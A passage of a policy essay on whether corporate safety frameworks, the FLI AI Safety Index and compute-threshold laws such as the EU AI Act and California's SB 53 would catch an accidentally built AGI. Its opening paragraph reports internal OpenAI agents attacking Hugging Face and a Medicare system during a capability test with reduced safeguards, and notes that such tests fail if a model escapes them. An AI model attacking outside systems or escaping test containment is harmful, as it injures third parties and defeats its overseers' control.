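The models mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare intrusion were internal OpenAI models with no planned release, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would not have covered them. In the Hugging Face case, the harm happened during a test of dangerous abilities, because OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to find out what its models could do. A test can reveal a new ability before it causes harm only if the system cannot use that ability to escape the test.

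## Whether large companies have safety plans, and what the law requires

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made the first attempt to list every project in the world working towards AGI and to record what each one did about safety. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) identified 45 projects in 30 countries and found that most of the projects were not active on safety. This finding is relevant to the last of the five conditions for an accident, that AGI arrives at a company with no safeguards in place.

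Three years later Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise and found 72 projects, 45 of them at for-profit companies. They searched academic journals, conference proceedings and the web, and added two sources that Baum hadn't used, the business database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project if it was trying to build AGI or something equivalent and had shown some public sign of activity in the previous three years. Most of the growth came from the more thorough search, since the 2017 methods would have found only 13 of the 39 new projects.

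They then read what each project had published and sorted the projects by their attitude to safety. Eighteen had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the issue without doing any safety work, four dismissed the concern, and the other 38 had published too little to classify. Of the 42 AGI projects based entirely in companies, 19 did safety work or at least acknowledged the issue. The other 23, more than half, either dismissed the concern or had published too little to classify.

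A project's silence about safety is weak evidence that it does no safety work, since it can do that work without announcing it. Many of the 72 projects were also tiny, and people aren't worried about a five-person company with no data centre. Two of the four largest projects, DeepMind and OpenAI, were collaborating on safety research at the time.

The survey also identified six projects that had been active in 2017 but were not publicly visible then. From this, Fitzgerald and colleagues guessed that outsiders were missing about six other active projects in 2020.

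A bigger gap for unintended AGI is that the surveys deliberately left out teams that worked only on deep learning, unless the team said it wanted AGI, because there were too many to cover. The 72 projects include DeepMind but not Google Brain, even though Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer were developing Meena there. The four engineers in the ad department would not have been on the list either. The surveys therefore provide evidence about how well prepared the deliberate projects were, but little about the rest.

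### Grades for the leading companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades the best-known AI companies about twice a year. For the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent nine companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They used 37 indicators, which they could weight as they liked. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

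The area closest to the accident scenario is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its safety research. In July 2025 no company scored above a D for its planning, the Guardian reported in *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025). The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in the next edition, in December, either. The highest grade has since risen by one step.

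| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The change from D to D+ probably means little, because the panel had a new member and the grades are averages of a few people's opinions. The written comments are more informative. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and did better than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

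The overall grades hide much of this weakness. A D+ is worth 1.3 points and an F nothing, so if the experts had failed Anthropic on existential safety its overall score would have been

$$2.66 - \frac{1.3}{6} \approx 2.44$$

which is still a C+. A company could have no strategy at all for controlling AGI and keep the best grade in the industry, as long as it published a lot and protected its whistleblowers.

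The grades may be too harsh. The experts saw mainly what companies had chosen to publish, and the institute admits that it can't always distinguish a bad practice from an undisclosed one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Google DeepMind got a D even though its researchers had published 145 pages on the dangers of AGI in 2025. A company with a low grade may therefore have a written plan that the experts didn't find convincing.

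The grades may also be too high. The institute has to assume that companies' reports are truthful, and its evidence ends five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. Its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and it argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The argument about scrutiny has some force for an unrecognised AGI, because thousands of outsiders could try a model on tasks its makers never thought of. But Mistral could not recall the model after somebody discovered what it could do.

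The institute chose companies mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard. Microsoft and Amazon, which own some of the world's largest data centres, are not among the nine. A company with a lot of hardware but no well-known chatbot would not be graded, even if its safety practices were poor.

### What a safety framework commits a company to

A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and responding to what it finds. The company lists the abilities it considers most dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes a threshold for each. It tests its models during development and promises stronger safeguards if one reaches a threshold. This can mean tighter security around the model, restrictions on users or a delay in release. For example, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because of its "Critical"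 threshold for cyber ability.

Five of the nine companies have published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The reviewers complained that the thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't tell what result would oblige a company to act. It is also often unclear who would decide. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' consent.

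For unforeseen AGI, the timing of the tests is probably the worst problem. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed anything about the timing, so the others may be no better. As with Meena, staff could be using an unexpectedly capable model before any outsider examined it.

The strongest promise in the early frameworks was to stop developing more capable models if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had made this promise but dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing roadmaps for future safety work and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review.

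Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company would not remove the danger if a rival with weaker safeguards were a few months behind. But every company can say the same about its rivals. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their commitments to pause.

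Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this support depends on several companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger or end a pause.

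The lost pledge matters less if a company reaches AGI unexpectedly, because that company would probably be ahead of its rivals, and Anthropic's revised policy still allows for a pause in that situation. However, the company might not know it was ahead, since rivals don't announce what they are running internally. If AGI arrived on schedule in a close race, the old pledge would have applied, but the new one probably wouldn't. Companies can also stop without having promised to, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

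A safety framework governs the models that a company already regards as frontier models, so these promises would not apply to the ad team's click predictor unless somebody had entered it in the testing programme. The department would need a rule that sends every large model for testing, whatever its purpose. The simplest way to define "large" is by the amount of computation.

### Laws that count operations

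Legislators in Europe and the United States have used training compute to define which AI models some rules apply to. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

Counting operations has an advantage in the case of an accident because nobody has to know what the model can do or what its makers wanted, and data centre staff already have most of the figures. If four engineers created an AGI without recognising it, the amount of computation might be the only relevant fact the company had on record.

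The two laws require different things from a company above the line.

**The EU** requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know in advance because training takes planning. The company then has to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

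**California** requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it does not require a notice when a model crosses the threshold. These companies must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are valuable because much of the trouble in 2026 involved unreleased models. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline does not make developers look for incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

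Neither law applies to every large computation. The EU's rules cover a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. California's cover a model trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output". The European definition depends on what the model can do, so it would include a general intelligence that nobody meant to build. The Californian one depends partly on what the designers intended, so a lawyer for the ad department could argue that the department had designed a click predictor and that the law didn't apply, however much computation the model used.

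### A project with 3 × 10²⁵ operations

Suppose the ad team gets approval for a training run of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The run would take about 62 days on 10,000 H100 chips and cost about $30 million at the price per FLOP implied by Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The team trains on web pages as well as click logs because it wants the program to understand the ads and write better ones. The company intends to use the program to sell advertising in Europe and California.

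The run is three times over the European threshold. At a steady speed, it crosses the line after a third of the time:

$$62\ \text{days} \times \frac{10^{25}}{3 \times 10^{25}} \approx 21\ \text{days}$$

If nobody had calculated the total beforehand, the notice would be due by about day 35, nearly four weeks before training ends. But the team needed its budget approved, so somebody knew from the start that the run would cross the threshold. On that reading, the two weeks start with the approval, and the company should notify the Commission before the model has learned much.

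One objection the company's lawyers would raise is that the program is a specialised advertising tool. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video, except where it does only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech. A program that only scored ads would very likely not count as general-purpose, but one that learned from the web and writes text probably would, even if the department calls it an advertising tool.

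The company could also object that the model is still in development, since the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market. That exemption conflicts with the idea of notifying early, and the company could use the ambiguity to delay notification. The exemption ends when the program goes into service. The Act's preamble also exempts models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a service the company sells to others, as choosing ads is to selling advertising.

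The run reaches only 30 percent of the compute threshold in California's SB 53, so the law imposes no duties for this model. Later training counts towards the total, but the team would need another $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to reach the threshold. The model could have reached it if the team had started from one of its company's own frontier models, because the law would also count that model's original training.

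| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Where the project stands | Three times over | 30 percent of the way |
| Is it the right kind of model? | Probably, since it learned from the web and writes text | Doubtful, since its makers designed it for ads |
| Notice to the authorities | Within two weeks | None |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Required once the rules apply | Not required for this model |

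If the company obeyed the European rules, it would have to test the program for abilities unrelated to clicks. Testers would then at least have a reason to check whether it can write software or break into a computer. I think this is the best protection these laws offer against unintended AGI, but it depends on someone in an advertising department knowing that a law about general-purpose AI could apply to them.

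### What the thresholds miss

The thresholds stay fixed while training becomes more efficient. Even at the slowest of the common estimates, a threefold gain per year, a model as good as Grok 4 would need less than $10^{26}$ FLOP about a year and a half after Grok 4's release, and less than $10^{25}$ after about three and a half years:

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 3} \approx 1.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{\ln 50}{\ln 3} \approx 3.6$$

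California's threshold would then miss such a model from early 2027, and Europe's would miss it from early 2029. At a rate of tenfold a year, Europe's threshold would miss it from the spring of 2027. The Commission can change its threshold or designate a smaller model as risky on other grounds, but it has to know about a model before it can designate it. A compute threshold would help least if an accidental AGI used a surprisingly efficient method.

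A threshold also leaves out most of what a company does with a model after training, such as connecting it to better tools or running thousands of agents on it.

Some firms that train AI models don't think of themselves as AI developers. For example, a hedge fund that trades only its own money might use a program that buys and sells shares but doesn't produce text. The fund would have no reason to think the program was a general-purpose model, and might never have counted the operations used to train it. It would have no safety framework and wouldn't appear in the index, and the EU's exemption for internal processes might cover the program even if it were general. If the program had learned to do much more than trade, the fund would have to discover that itself.

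Newer American measures don't close these gaps. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law in its final version. It has the same threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Large developers must also register with the state, which again depends on a company recognising that it is a large developer. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 with the New York and California laws as state legislation in force or forthcoming, and its reviewers could consult all three when they graded the companies.

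On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. If the controls covered a whole company, they could apply to its advertising department as well as its AI laboratory, and an auditor who checked records of chip use might question why the advertising department had used 10,000 chips for two months. But the accord is voluntary, so no court can make a company show its auditor those records.
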